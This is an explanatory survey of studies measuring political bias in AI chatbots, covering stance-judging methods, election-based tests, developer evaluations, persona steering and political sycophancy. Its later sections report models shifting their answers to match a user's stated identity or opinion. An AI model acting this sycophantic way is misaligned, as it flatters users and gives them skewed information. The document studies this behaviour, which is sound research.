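In a country with many parties, a chatbot's left-of-centre position does not determine which party it will name when asked for voting advice. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that used a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election. Its lead author, Stephanie Brandl, says that all the most popular chatbots have a general political bias and also tend to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

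A direct test would give the same models the same statements in open-ended and forced-choice formats and compare the results issue by issue. The Swedish study described below collected the open-ended half of this data by asking six models to write about statements from voting advice questionnaires. Someone would still have to collect the models' forced-choice answers.

### How researchers score open text

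When a model writes an essay instead of choosing a listed option, researchers need a way to judge which side the essay takes. Most studies now use another language model, called a judge or grader, and check a sample of its labels against human labels.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) uses six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, and refusal. "Mostly" means the text argues for one side but briefly mentions the other. Two of the researchers labelled 500 texts and disagreed on only 14. The best of 13 candidate judges, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a macro F1 of 0.77 against the human labels. F1 combines the share of a label's texts that the judge finds with the share of its uses of that label that are correct. Macro F1 is the average across labels, and a perfect score is 1. When the researchers merged "only" with "mostly", the score rose to 0.88,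 and the judge almost never mistook one side for the other. Such a judge is good enough to establish which side a text takes, but less reliable on how one-sided the text is.

The judging prompt also affects the score. In an earlier version of the paper, *IssueBench* (2025), the same Llama model scored between 0.62 and 0.77 depending on which of eight judging prompts it received.

Random errors largely average out over thousands of texts, but a judge's own political bias does not. Suppose a model writes 100 balanced texts about a wealth tax and the judge labels ten of them "mostly pro" (+1 on a scale from −2 to +2). The model's score rises from 0 to 0.1, and a larger sample will not correct this error. An overall F1 score cannot show this bias, so researchers would need to report mistakes on left-wing and right-wing texts separately.

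### What models write when nobody asks for a side

Röttger and colleagues built their prompts from 1.77 million messages that people had sent to chatbots. They used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,100 on political matters, grouped these by topic and derived 212 issues. Annotators then replaced the issue in the requests for writing help with a placeholder, which gave 3,916 templates. They kept the users' spelling, as in "write me a poeem about". Each issue has a neutral framing ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. Combining every template with every framing of each issue gives 2,490,576 prompts. The experiments used a subset of 1,000 templates.

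Ten models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the texts. A model had a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its texts received the same label. Every model had a clear tendency on more than 70 percent of the issues under the neutral framing. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues and argued for or against 111 of those. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies. But the model also wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree. Its texts on the ethics of abortion were almost always neutral.

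The models usually argued for a side when asked to. GPT-4o mini did so consistently on 79 percent of the issues under the positive framing and 93 percent under the negative one. The more one-sidedly models praised something by default, the less often they wrote purely critical texts about it on request (a correlation of −0.58 across issues).

The ten models had very similar profiles. They differed most clearly on China: the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were more favourable to the country's political system and often neutral about its internet restrictions. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) extended the method to 60 issues in English and Chinese. On issues concerning China, 10.9 percent of DeepSeek's English texts and 30.2 percent of its Chinese texts argued only in favour. The judge was about equally accurate in both languages, so its errors are unlikely to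 explain the gap.

For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American visitors to a political quiz site. They subtracted the share of opposing texts from the share of supporting texts, and did the same with the visitors' no and yes votes. On the resulting scale from −1 to +1, the models were on average 0.27 points from Democratic voters and 0.77 points from Republican voters.

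They also found the models more extreme than either party's voters on eight issues, but this comparison is less reliable. A divided electorate scores near zero even if every voter has a firm opinion, while a model that mildly favours one side in every text scores ±1. Neutral texts pull a model's score towards zero, whereas the site's voters could answer only yes or no.

Larger models do not seem to be more neutral than smaller ones. In most of the model families that Röttger and colleagues tested, larger models had clear tendencies on more issues, though many of those tendencies were neutral. *Fair or Framed?* (2025), which examined news articles written by language models, also found that larger models were not more neutral.

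### The Swedish election study

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, adapted this method to Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 issues with 77 writing tasks and three framings, in Swedish, and collected 148,302 responses from six models, of which 146,350 contained text. Most of the blank responses came from DeepSeek, which reached its length limit before writing a visible answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the texts using the same six labels.

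The table shows on how many of the 107 neutrally framed issues at least half of a model's texts received a given label.

| Model | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | Mostly or only con |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

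No model mostly opposed any of the proposals, although the proposals included leaving NATO and leaving the European Union. A likely reason is the wording of the prompts. The American study used topics, such as "capitalism", but the Swedish issues are proposals, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro". Inserted into a template, that proposal became a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which the researchers counted as a neutral prompt. The models readily argued against a proposal when the prompt called it a bad idea, and on average at least 97 percent of each model's texts then opposed it.

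Two of the issues can be used to check for this effect. On the −2 to +2 scale, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Few people would support both. The scores look like a written form of yes-saying, which researchers could correct for by including the opposite of every proposal.

Grok scored −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal, so it took the conservative side on both, although the two proposals lean in opposite political directions. It was also more favourable than the others to strict proposals on migration and crime, such as deporting foreign nationals for minor offences (+1.43, against an average of +0.63). Because those proposals all lean the same way, part of the gap could come from Grok's greater readiness to argue for whatever the prompt proposed.

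To compare the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, Bruinsma and colleagues used 97 issues on which voting advice tools had coded every party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. If $b_i$ is the model's average position on issue $i$ and $p_i$ the party's, the distance is:

$$D = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} |b_i - p_i|$$

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the result as a sign of moderation.

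That reading calls for some caution because of how the formula treats neutral texts. If a model wrote only neutral texts, every $b_i$ would be zero, and its distance to a party would be the average size of the party's codes, which is 1 plus the share of issues coded ±2. The model would therefore be closest to whichever party had the fewest "completely agree" and "completely disagree" answers, regardless of that party's politics. For GPT, which wrote many neutral texts, this could explain much of the ranking.

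The researchers had not finished checking the judge against human coders when the paper appeared in September 2026. They tested each prompt without chat history and plan to study what happens when a chatbot has more information about its user.

### Thirty-word answers and readers' impressions

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested six models for The Washington Post, using questions from researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth and limiting answers to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning positions: 80 percent for GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Gab's Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya leaned left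 although Gab markets it as conservative. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 percent of its answers.

The original study used 30 questions. If the Post used the same number, Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. Schaul asked each model every question five times to check for chance variation, and a small OpenAI model scored the answers. The shares remained fairly stable.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. This objection is fair, because the word limit may force a model that would spend three paragraphs on one side and two on the other to leave out one side. The scoring also gives balanced and lopsided answers the same score as long as both sides appear.

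The Stanford and Dartmouth study measured how people perceived the answers by having 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 models, which produced 180,126 assessments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and they saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived this lean in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions.

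Human raters avoid the problem of a biased judging model, but they may perceive a slant in an accurate statement of fact that favours one party. A short instruction can also change how slanted a model appears. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), raters found the models' answers more neutral when the models were told to be neutral.

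### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with a neutral question, two mildly slanted ones and two emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint,
- amplifying the user's slant,
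- presenting political opinions as the model's own,
- covering one side more than the other when the user did not ask for that,
- refusing without good reason.

Among the older models, o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mostly on charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect.

The overall score has no plus or minus sign, so it does not show which side a model favours. It also measures agreement with OpenAI's own standard of objectivity, which the company illustrated with reference answers. The detailed evaluation covers American English and leaves out web search. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the estimate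 would mean that fewer than 1 percent of political responses show signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares six models' answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one to defend a Democratic health policy and another to defend a Republican one. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The test records refusals and mentions of opposing views separately. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected the share of Sonnet's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28 to 35 percent.

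A model can serve both sides equally well when asked and still favour one when the user names neither. The test gives little information about that bias because most of the paired prompts ask for a particular side or come from an identifiable political perspective. It also focuses on American politics and examines only one reply at a time. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their developers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

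Both companies used their own models as graders. To check for bias, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness for 92 percent of pairs. But if each grader passed about 90 percent of pairs, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.56. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed it.

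In June 2026, Anthropic told the Post that it tests for bias before every model launch, and OpenAI said it works to measure and reduce political bias. However, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the study of opposed prompts mentioned earlier, found no steady improvement from release to release.

### Why the rankings differ

OpenAI's models were the most neutral in Sweden and the most one-sided in the Post's test. The table compares four developers on three measures.

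| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish issues with mostly neutral texts, of 107 | 77 | 43 | 31 | 9 |
| Thirty-word answers with only left-leaning positions | 80% | 7% | 43% | 40% |
| Even-handed pairs | 89% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

Some of the differences may come from the models themselves, because the studies mostly tested different versions of each developer's models. The exceptions are Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in both the Swedish study and Anthropic's, and Grok 4.3, tested in both the Swedish study and the Post's. The tasks also differed in length. Texts in the Swedish study could run to about a thousand tokens, which leaves room for both sides. But length can't explain all the differences, because the Stanford and Dartmouth study allowed longer answers than the Post did, and its raters also found OpenAI's models, though older ones, the most slanted.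 Asking one model the same questions in the same language with limits of 30, 100 and 500 words would isolate the effect of length.

Grok 4 scored 96 percent on Anthropic's test by treating opposite requests almost equally well, but Grok 4.3 seldom wrote a neutral text in Swedish. A single model could produce both results, because Anthropic's test measures how a model responds when asked for a particular side, and the Swedish test measures what it writes when no side is requested.

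A model can show a slight lean in a forced choice and leave it out of an essay. It might give "agree" a probability of 0.6 on a wealth tax and still write a balanced essay about the tax every time. At temperature zero, the questionnaire would record "agree" in every run, while a stance judge would label every essay as neutral. Someone who wants an explanation of the tax will read the essay, so the forced answer would exaggerate the lean they see.

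### Three ways to count neutral answers and refusals

Suppose a model writes ten texts about a proposal. Three support it, one opposes it and six are neutral. If support is scored as +1 and opposition as −1, the result depends on how the researcher treats the neutral texts.

| Treatment of neutral texts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | (3 − 1) / 4 | +0.50 |
| Score them as the midpoint | (3 − 1) / 10 | +0.20 |
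| Report them separately | 3, 6 and 1 of 10 | 30% for, 60% neutral, 10% against |

Dropping the neutral texts shows which side the model favours when it takes one, but it makes a mostly neutral model look partisan. Here it also leaves only four texts, and a model with no preference would produce three or more supporting texts out of four about 31 percent of the time.

Scoring neutral texts as zero measures the average slant of everything the model writes. But a second model that supports the proposal in six texts, opposes it in four and never writes a neutral one gets the same +0.20 as the first. If the researcher drops neutral texts, the first model scores +0.50 and the second still scores +0.20, so whether they appear equally slanted depends entirely on how the researcher treats neutral texts.

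The choice of how to score neutral texts and refusals also changes real results. Of Grok's 77 texts on a third legal gender, 12 were supportive, 25 neutral, 37 opposed and 3 refusals. Bruinsma and colleagues drop refusals and score neutral texts as zero, which gives −0.46 on their scale from −2 to +2. Dropping the neutral texts too would give −0.69, and scoring both neutral texts and refusals as zero would give −0.44.

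Refusals made up only 0.9 percent of the texts in that study, too few to matter much, but they can hide a bias when they are frequent and one-sided. Suppose a model writes all ten essays requested for left-wing policies but refuses three of the ten for right-wing ones. If the researcher drops the refusals, the model appears to have followed every instruction. Scoring them at the midpoint treats them like balanced essays, even though a user who is refused gets no essay.

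Reporting the three shares separately is the safest default, because readers can calculate either score from them but can't recover the shares from either score. Studies should also break down refusal rates by side and issue. For 24 issues in the American study, Llama 3.1 8B refused at least half of the requests for a positive text. Many of these were probably requests to praise crimes or hateful ideologies, and refusing those is weak evidence of a preference for left or right.

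## How personas and the user's own politics move the answers

A chatbot that writes a balanced essay about a wealth tax for an anonymous user may write a different one if it is told to play a conservative, or if the user has mentioned voting Republican. Most political tests include neither a persona nor any information about the user's politics, so they measure a model's baseline answers but not how much those answers can change.

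### Roles for the model and facts about the user

The prompt "You are a conservative" assigns the model a role, while "I am a conservative" describes the user without assigning one, so changes in the model's answers should be judged differently in the two cases. A model asked to play a conservative should shift its answers, and failing to do so means it hasn't followed the instruction. A user who mentions being conservative and then asks whether rent control works has not asked for a conservative answer, so a shift towards that user's side may be sycophancy.

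Either kind of information can take the form of a short label or a full description.

| | Short label | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Role for the model | "You are a conservative." | Several paragraphs on what "you" believe about markets, order and tradition |
| Fact about the user | "I am a conservative." | The user's age, job, party and past conversations |

A role usually goes in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Facts about the user can come from the user's messages or from stored data. ChatGPT can carry these facts from one chat to the next through custom instructions and memory. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) examines the effect of these two features on political answers. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares several cues for the same persona, such as a name in the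 system prompt and a name in the user's message, and finds that their effects differ.

### Displacement and proximity

A researcher can measure a persona's effect by how far the answers moved or by where they ended up. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, call the first displacement and the second proximity. If $x_0$ is the baseline score, $x_p$ the score under the persona and $t$ the score the persona aims for, then on one axis:

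$$\text{displacement} = |x_p - x_0| \qquad \text{proximity} = |x_p - t|$$

A lower proximity value means that the answers ended closer to the target.

The two measures can rank the same personas in opposite orders. On an economic scale from 0 (fully right-wing) to 100 (fully left-wing), a model might have a baseline of 60, and a left-wing persona and a right-wing persona might each move it 80 percent of the way to their end of the scale.

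| Persona | Target | Score reached | Displacement | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 100 | 92 | 32 | 8 |
| Right-wing | 0 | 12 | 48 | 12 |

The model looks more responsive to the right-wing persona when measured by displacement, but more responsive to the left-wing one when measured by proximity. It covered the same share of the available distance in both cases, so these differences come entirely from its starting point. If it had started at 50, each persona would have moved it 40 points and left it 10 points short. Since most models start on the left, a study that reports only displacement will tend to find that they are easier to push to the right.

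### Seven models under twelve personas

Bućan and colleagues tested seven commercial models in May 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They used a 70-item questionnaire modelled on 8values, an online quiz similar to the Political Compass. The questionnaire has five answer options, including a neutral one, and four axes: economic, diplomatic, government (liberty to authority) and society (progress to tradition).

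The 12 personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths. Each was a text of 70 to 250 words in the system prompt, written in the second person so that the model would answer as the persona rather than describe it. The most radical left-wing text presented all wealth as theft. At a temperature of 0.7, every model answered every item ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers.

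The persona text accounted for about 88 percent of the variance in scores on the economic axis and 93 percent on the society axis, while the choice of model accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 percent. Differences in how the models responded to particular personas accounted for a further 8.4 and 5.1 percent, so the models differed more in these responses than in their average positions. The researchers acknowledge that the persona shares are large partly because they chose personas that span the political range. Milder personas would have explained less. Sakhawat and colleagues, who varied the questionnaire but not the persona, attributed most of the variance to the model.

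The table shows the average results for the strongest persona in each direction. Displacement is the straight-line distance on the economic and society axes together, while proximity covers only the axis the persona targets.

| Persona | Displacement | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

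As in the worked example, the models moved further to the right than to the left on economic questions, but ended closer to the left-wing target. Six of the seven started on the left, and Grok, at 45.8, started slightly to the right of the midpoint. Bućan and colleagues conclude that models may have seemed easier to steer to the right in earlier reports because of where they started, and not because they were more likely to comply.

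That explanation fits the social personas less well. The models started in the progressive half of the society axis, so the libertarian persona had less distance to cover, yet it left them further from its target than the authoritarian persona did. The same happened on the government axis, which these personas address most directly. The average baseline there was about 56, close to the middle. The authoritarian persona moved the models 49.9 points, 89 percent of the way to the authoritarian end, while the libertarian persona moved them 29.3 points, 67 percent of the way to the other end. The baseline explains little of that gap. The models may have complied more fully with the authoritarian text, or that text may have given clearer guidance on the questions.

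Stronger wording did not always produce more movement. On the economic axis, five of the seven models scored less left-wing under the radical left persona than under the middle-strength one, a pattern that Bućan and colleagues call saturation. Neutral answers do not explain it, since they fell from 37.9 percent at baseline to 1.9 percent under the radical persona. The researchers argue that a model that only mirrored its prompt would have kept moving, and that safety training may limit extreme answers. They also leave open a simpler explanation, which is that the pattern comes from the questionnaire. A revolutionary who wants to abolish private companies might reject a proposal to regulate them, and the scoring key would count that answer as more right-wing.

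Neutral answers also make it harder to compare models. At baseline, Gemini chose the neutral option for 6.4 percent of its answers and Qwen for 81.6 percent. A model that answered every item neutrally would score 50. If a left-wing persona then moved its score to 92, its displacement would be 42 points, even though it hadn't changed sides on any question. Qwen had the second-highest average displacement (33.3) and Gemini the second-lowest (26.5), which would fit if some of the displacement comes from models leaving neutral. Seven models are too few to confirm this, but a study could count moves from neutral to a side separately from moves between sides.

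The personas shifted much the same answers in different models. Under the strongest personas, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question shifts ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. Models from seven companies therefore seem to associate similar answers with a hardline authoritarian or a free-market enthusiast.

The models also tend to link political views that usually go together. In one follow-up, each persona specified a position on both the economic and society axes. All seven models came 5.8 to 12.9 points closer to the familiar combinations (left with progressive, right with traditional) than to the two unusual ones. In another, a persona that combined right-wing economics with strong government moved every model into the traditional half of the society axis, although the persona's text didn't mention that axis. The questionnaire may explain some of this, because a single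 item can count towards more than one axis.

Persona length alone does not explain the effect. A neutral 228-word persona moved DeepSeek, the only model that received it, by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 points for the four strongest political personas. But the researchers tested only one wording of each persona and did not reword or reverse the questions. The models followed the persona texts on this questionnaire, but their new answers might still change if the questions were reworded or reversed, as baseline answers often do.

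### Synthetic personas and model size

Those 12 personas stated their politics openly. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 200,000 personas, most of which did not. Each was a short synthetic description, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian from Ankara, and seven open models answered the 62 Compass propositions as each persona.

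Most of the answers stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant. Across all the personas, each of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had scores covering 14 to 35 percent of the compass's area, compared with 37 to 49 percent for each of the three models with 70 billion or more.

A model can cover more of the compass even if the typical persona moves it no further. Llama 3.1 covered 35 percent of the compass at 8B and 49 percent at 70B, but the average distance of its scores from their own centre fell slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45 points. The larger model reached positions further from that centre for a minority of personas. In the Qwen 2.5 family, both figures rose, with coverage going from 14 to 37 percent and average distance from 0.76 to 1.28 points.

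Business personas shifted the answers to the economic right and history personas shifted them to the left, in line with common associations. The differences were concentrated in a few propositions, including those about regulating companies and treating land and drinking water as goods for sale. Some persona descriptions mention politics outright, so the study cannot separate the effect of an occupation from that of other hints.

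In a second experiment, the researchers added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table shows the average shift in compass points for two model families. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authority.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | Social | "Left-libertarian": economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
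| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The large models moved several times as far under the first label as under the second. At least part of that difference exists because they started in the libertarian left.

Some models moved in the wrong direction on the economic axis, which the baseline cannot explain. Under the "left-libertarian" label, Qwen 2.5 7B moved 2.83 points to the economic right, further than it moved under "right-authoritarian". Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B also moved to the right. The word "libertarian" may be responsible, because in American usage it usually refers to supporters of free markets, and a small model might give it more weight than "left". All three models moved in the requested direction on the social axis, which fits this explanation. Testing "left-wing"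 and "libertarian" separately would help check it.

Larger models followed these labels more reliably. Debevc and colleagues also found that the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models separated the personas more clearly, although the authoritarian-left persona did not move most of these larger models in the intended social direction. But size did not make the results robust to wording. When Bernardelle and colleagues rephrased the prompt, the centre of Llama 3.3 70B's scores moved by 0.85 points on average, compared with 0.58 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

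### Labels, category descriptions and names

The form of a persona matters even when its content stays the same. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, varied two features of the prompt. The first was how it conveyed the person's identity:

- a label ("a Hispanic woman"),
- a description by category ("a person of race Hispanic and gender female"),
- a name ("Ms. Hernandez").

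The second was how it assigned the role: directly ("You are ..."), in the third person ("Think of ..."), or through an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about their race and gender.

Five open models then answered 100 survey questions, and the researchers compared their answers with those of the corresponding groups of Americans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move between the answer options, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. OLMo 2 7B came closest to the human answers. With a label or a category description, its average distance was 0.14 when the prompt assigned the role directly and 0.12 in the interview format. With names, it was 0.14 in every format. Random answers would have had a distance of 0.25.

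The label and the category description therefore performed about equally well, and the interview format made more difference than either. In another task, in which the models wrote self-descriptions, names and the interview format both reduced the number of stereotyped words. The personas specified only race and gender, so the study does not compare a political label with a long account of someone's views.

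Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, were further from the human answers than random guessing was. Llama put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on one option in 88 percent of cases. It was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but it assigned that opinion to nearly everyone in the group. A persona can therefore move a model's answers to the correct side while the model still understates how divided the group is.

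### When worked examples did more than instructions

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Plasticity* that political instructions in the system prompt had little effect in most models. This seems to contradict Bućan and colleagues.

The researchers expanded a 20-item questionnaire published by J. C. Lester in 1996 into 200 yes-or-no questions, half on economic freedom and half on personal freedom. A "yes" always favoured more freedom, as in "Should the state stop using taxes to subsidize art and entertainment?" For each model, they subtracted the number of "yes" answers under a right-wing prompt from the number under a left-wing one. This difference measures how far apart the two prompts placed the model, but not how far either prompt moved it from its baseline.

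The first experiments covered eight small open models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano:

1. The system prompt contained a label, for example "Answer based on a left ideology". Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few answers, and the changes had no consistent direction. Gemma 2 2B and the two GPT-5 models changed many.
2. The system prompt also described a left-wing or right-wing position on nine topics, such as abortion, gun control and healthcare. The results were similar.
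3. The user's message contained four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers. Most models now shifted substantially, mainly on economic freedom.

The examples in the third experiment could have taught the models simply to say yes or no. To prevent this, the researchers wrote two opposite questions for each topic and chose between them at random, so that a left-wing answer was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". The shift grew steadily as they increased the number of examples from one to nine.

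The results on reversed questions cast doubt on that success. The researchers rewrote all 200 questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. A model that had taken on a political view should then have switched its answers to keep the same position. Most models instead shifted in the wrong direction, and by more than before. Only Gemma 2 2B and the GPT-5 models still shifted in the expected direction.

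Yes-saying would produce this pattern if the left-wing examples increased it more than the right-wing ones did. The extra "yes" answers would count as support for more freedom on the original questions and for less freedom on the reversed ones. Since the examples were balanced, the model cannot simply have copied their most common answer, but something in their wording may still have made "yes" more likely. Bianchi and colleagues suggest instead that the models' training data included similar questionnaires and that the models answer more cautiously when a question openly tests for liberal views. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

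A final experiment mixed original and reversed questions to cancel out the models' tendency to say yes. It used nine worked examples, six languages and larger models. The GPT-5 models still shifted on both axes in every language. Most other models shifted little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted at all in English. So for most models, the worked examples no longer had a large effect once this tendency was cancelled out.

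The average probability of "yes" also changed much less than the number of "yes" answers, even in the models that shifted most. Many answers must have had probabilities near 50 percent, so a small change was enough to reverse them.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between model generations explain part of the conflict. Bućan and colleagues tested large commercial models from 2025 and 2026, whereas eight of the eleven models in Bianchi and colleagues' first experiments were older open models with at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and nano, the newest of the eleven, responded to system prompts, but so did the small, older Gemma 2 2B, while GPT-4.1 did not.

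Persona length seems to matter less than one might expect. The nine-topic descriptions were about 100 words long, within the 70 to 250 words that Bućan and colleagues used, but they worked no better than a label.

A more likely explanation is how well the personas match the questions. Bućan and colleagues' economic personas state economic principles, which bear directly on the economic questions. The nine topics are mostly social, so a model that has read about abortion and gun control still has to infer a view on arts subsidies. Some of the freedom questions also have no obvious left-wing or right-wing answer. One asks whether all voluntary sports should be legal, however violent, and a model that gives the same answer for a left-wing and a right-wing persona may be portraying both correctly.

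The format of the questions probably contributed as well. With five options, a persona can cause displacement by moving a model from neutral to "agree" or from "agree" to "strongly agree", whereas with yes or no, only a change of side counts. In the system-prompt experiments, four examples with random answers, about everyday matters such as taking off shoes indoors, also came between the persona and the question and may have weakened the persona's influence.

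Running Bućan and colleagues' persona texts with the same models, on both the original and reversed freedom questions, would show how much each difference contributes. It would also add the reversal test their study lacks.

### "I am" against "you are"

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) directly compares giving a model a role with telling it who the user is, using 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from eleven German elections. At baseline, all six commercial models tested agreed most with left-wing and green parties. The prompts then introduced the leaders of six parliamentary groups by name, party, gender, year of birth and education. One version began "I am", which presented the leader as the user, and the other began "You are", which gave the model the leader's role. Both asked the model to agree, disagree or stay neutral.

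The researchers expected "I am" prompts to shift the answers only partly and "you are" prompts to replace the baseline entirely. The table shows GPT-3.5's agreement with each leader's own party, in percent, and the party it agreed with most under both prompts.

| Leader's party | Baseline | "I am" | "You are" | Closest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 | Greens |
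| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 | CDU/CSU |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 | Greens |
| FDP (economic liberal) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 | FDP |
| AfD (far right) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 | CDU/CSU or FDP |
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 | Greens |

Every persona raised the model's agreement with that persona's party, but only three of the six made that party the closest match. The AfD leader persona produced the largest gain under "I am", 11.3 points, yet the model's agreement with the AfD was still only a little over 50 percent, compared with about 63 percent for the CDU/CSU and FDP. The model moved to the right in general but did not reproduce the AfD's own positions, possibly because it had not learned the party's programme well enough to play its leader accurately.

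The "You are" and "I am" prompts differed in effect for three of the leaders. "You are" had more effect for the CDU/CSU leader, and "I am" had more for the leaders of the Greens and the Left. The gaps were 3.0 to 4.4 points, while scores varied by only about 1 point between repeated runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Batzner and colleagues saw no notable difference between the two prompts, which is right for the other three leaders.

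The researchers argue that "personalization" describes the result better than "sycophancy", because their test measures neither flattery nor how users perceive the answers. The design also calls for caution, because when a person introduces himself as a party leader and then submits a list of policy statements, the model may treat this as a request to fill in the form for him. Saying "I am a party leader" would then have nearly the same effect as saying "you are a party leader", and we would learn little from the answers about what the model writes when a conservative asks it to explain a policy.

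### The user's identity and the user's opinion

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. The researchers gave 13 models 450 short, neutral news reports about policy dilemmas and asked for opinions of up to 200 words. Some prompts also described the user as a member of one of nine political groups defined by the Pew Research Center, some added a first-person argument for one side without any information about the user, and some added both. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the responses from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers compared each score with the score for the response to the report alone.

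The user's identity shifted the answers of all 13 models, even when the user had expressed no opinion and the models had to infer what someone from that group would think. The gap between the average shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

A stated opinion had almost the reverse effect. Llama responded most, with a gap of 10.3 points between its answers after right-wing and left-wing arguments. Kimi moved 5.2 points against the user's side, perhaps because a one-sided argument prompted it to supply the other side. A sycophancy test that used only stated opinions would therefore have rated Kimi as resistant. Across the 13 models, those more susceptible to the user's identity tended to be less susceptible to a stated opinion, with a correlation of −0.76.

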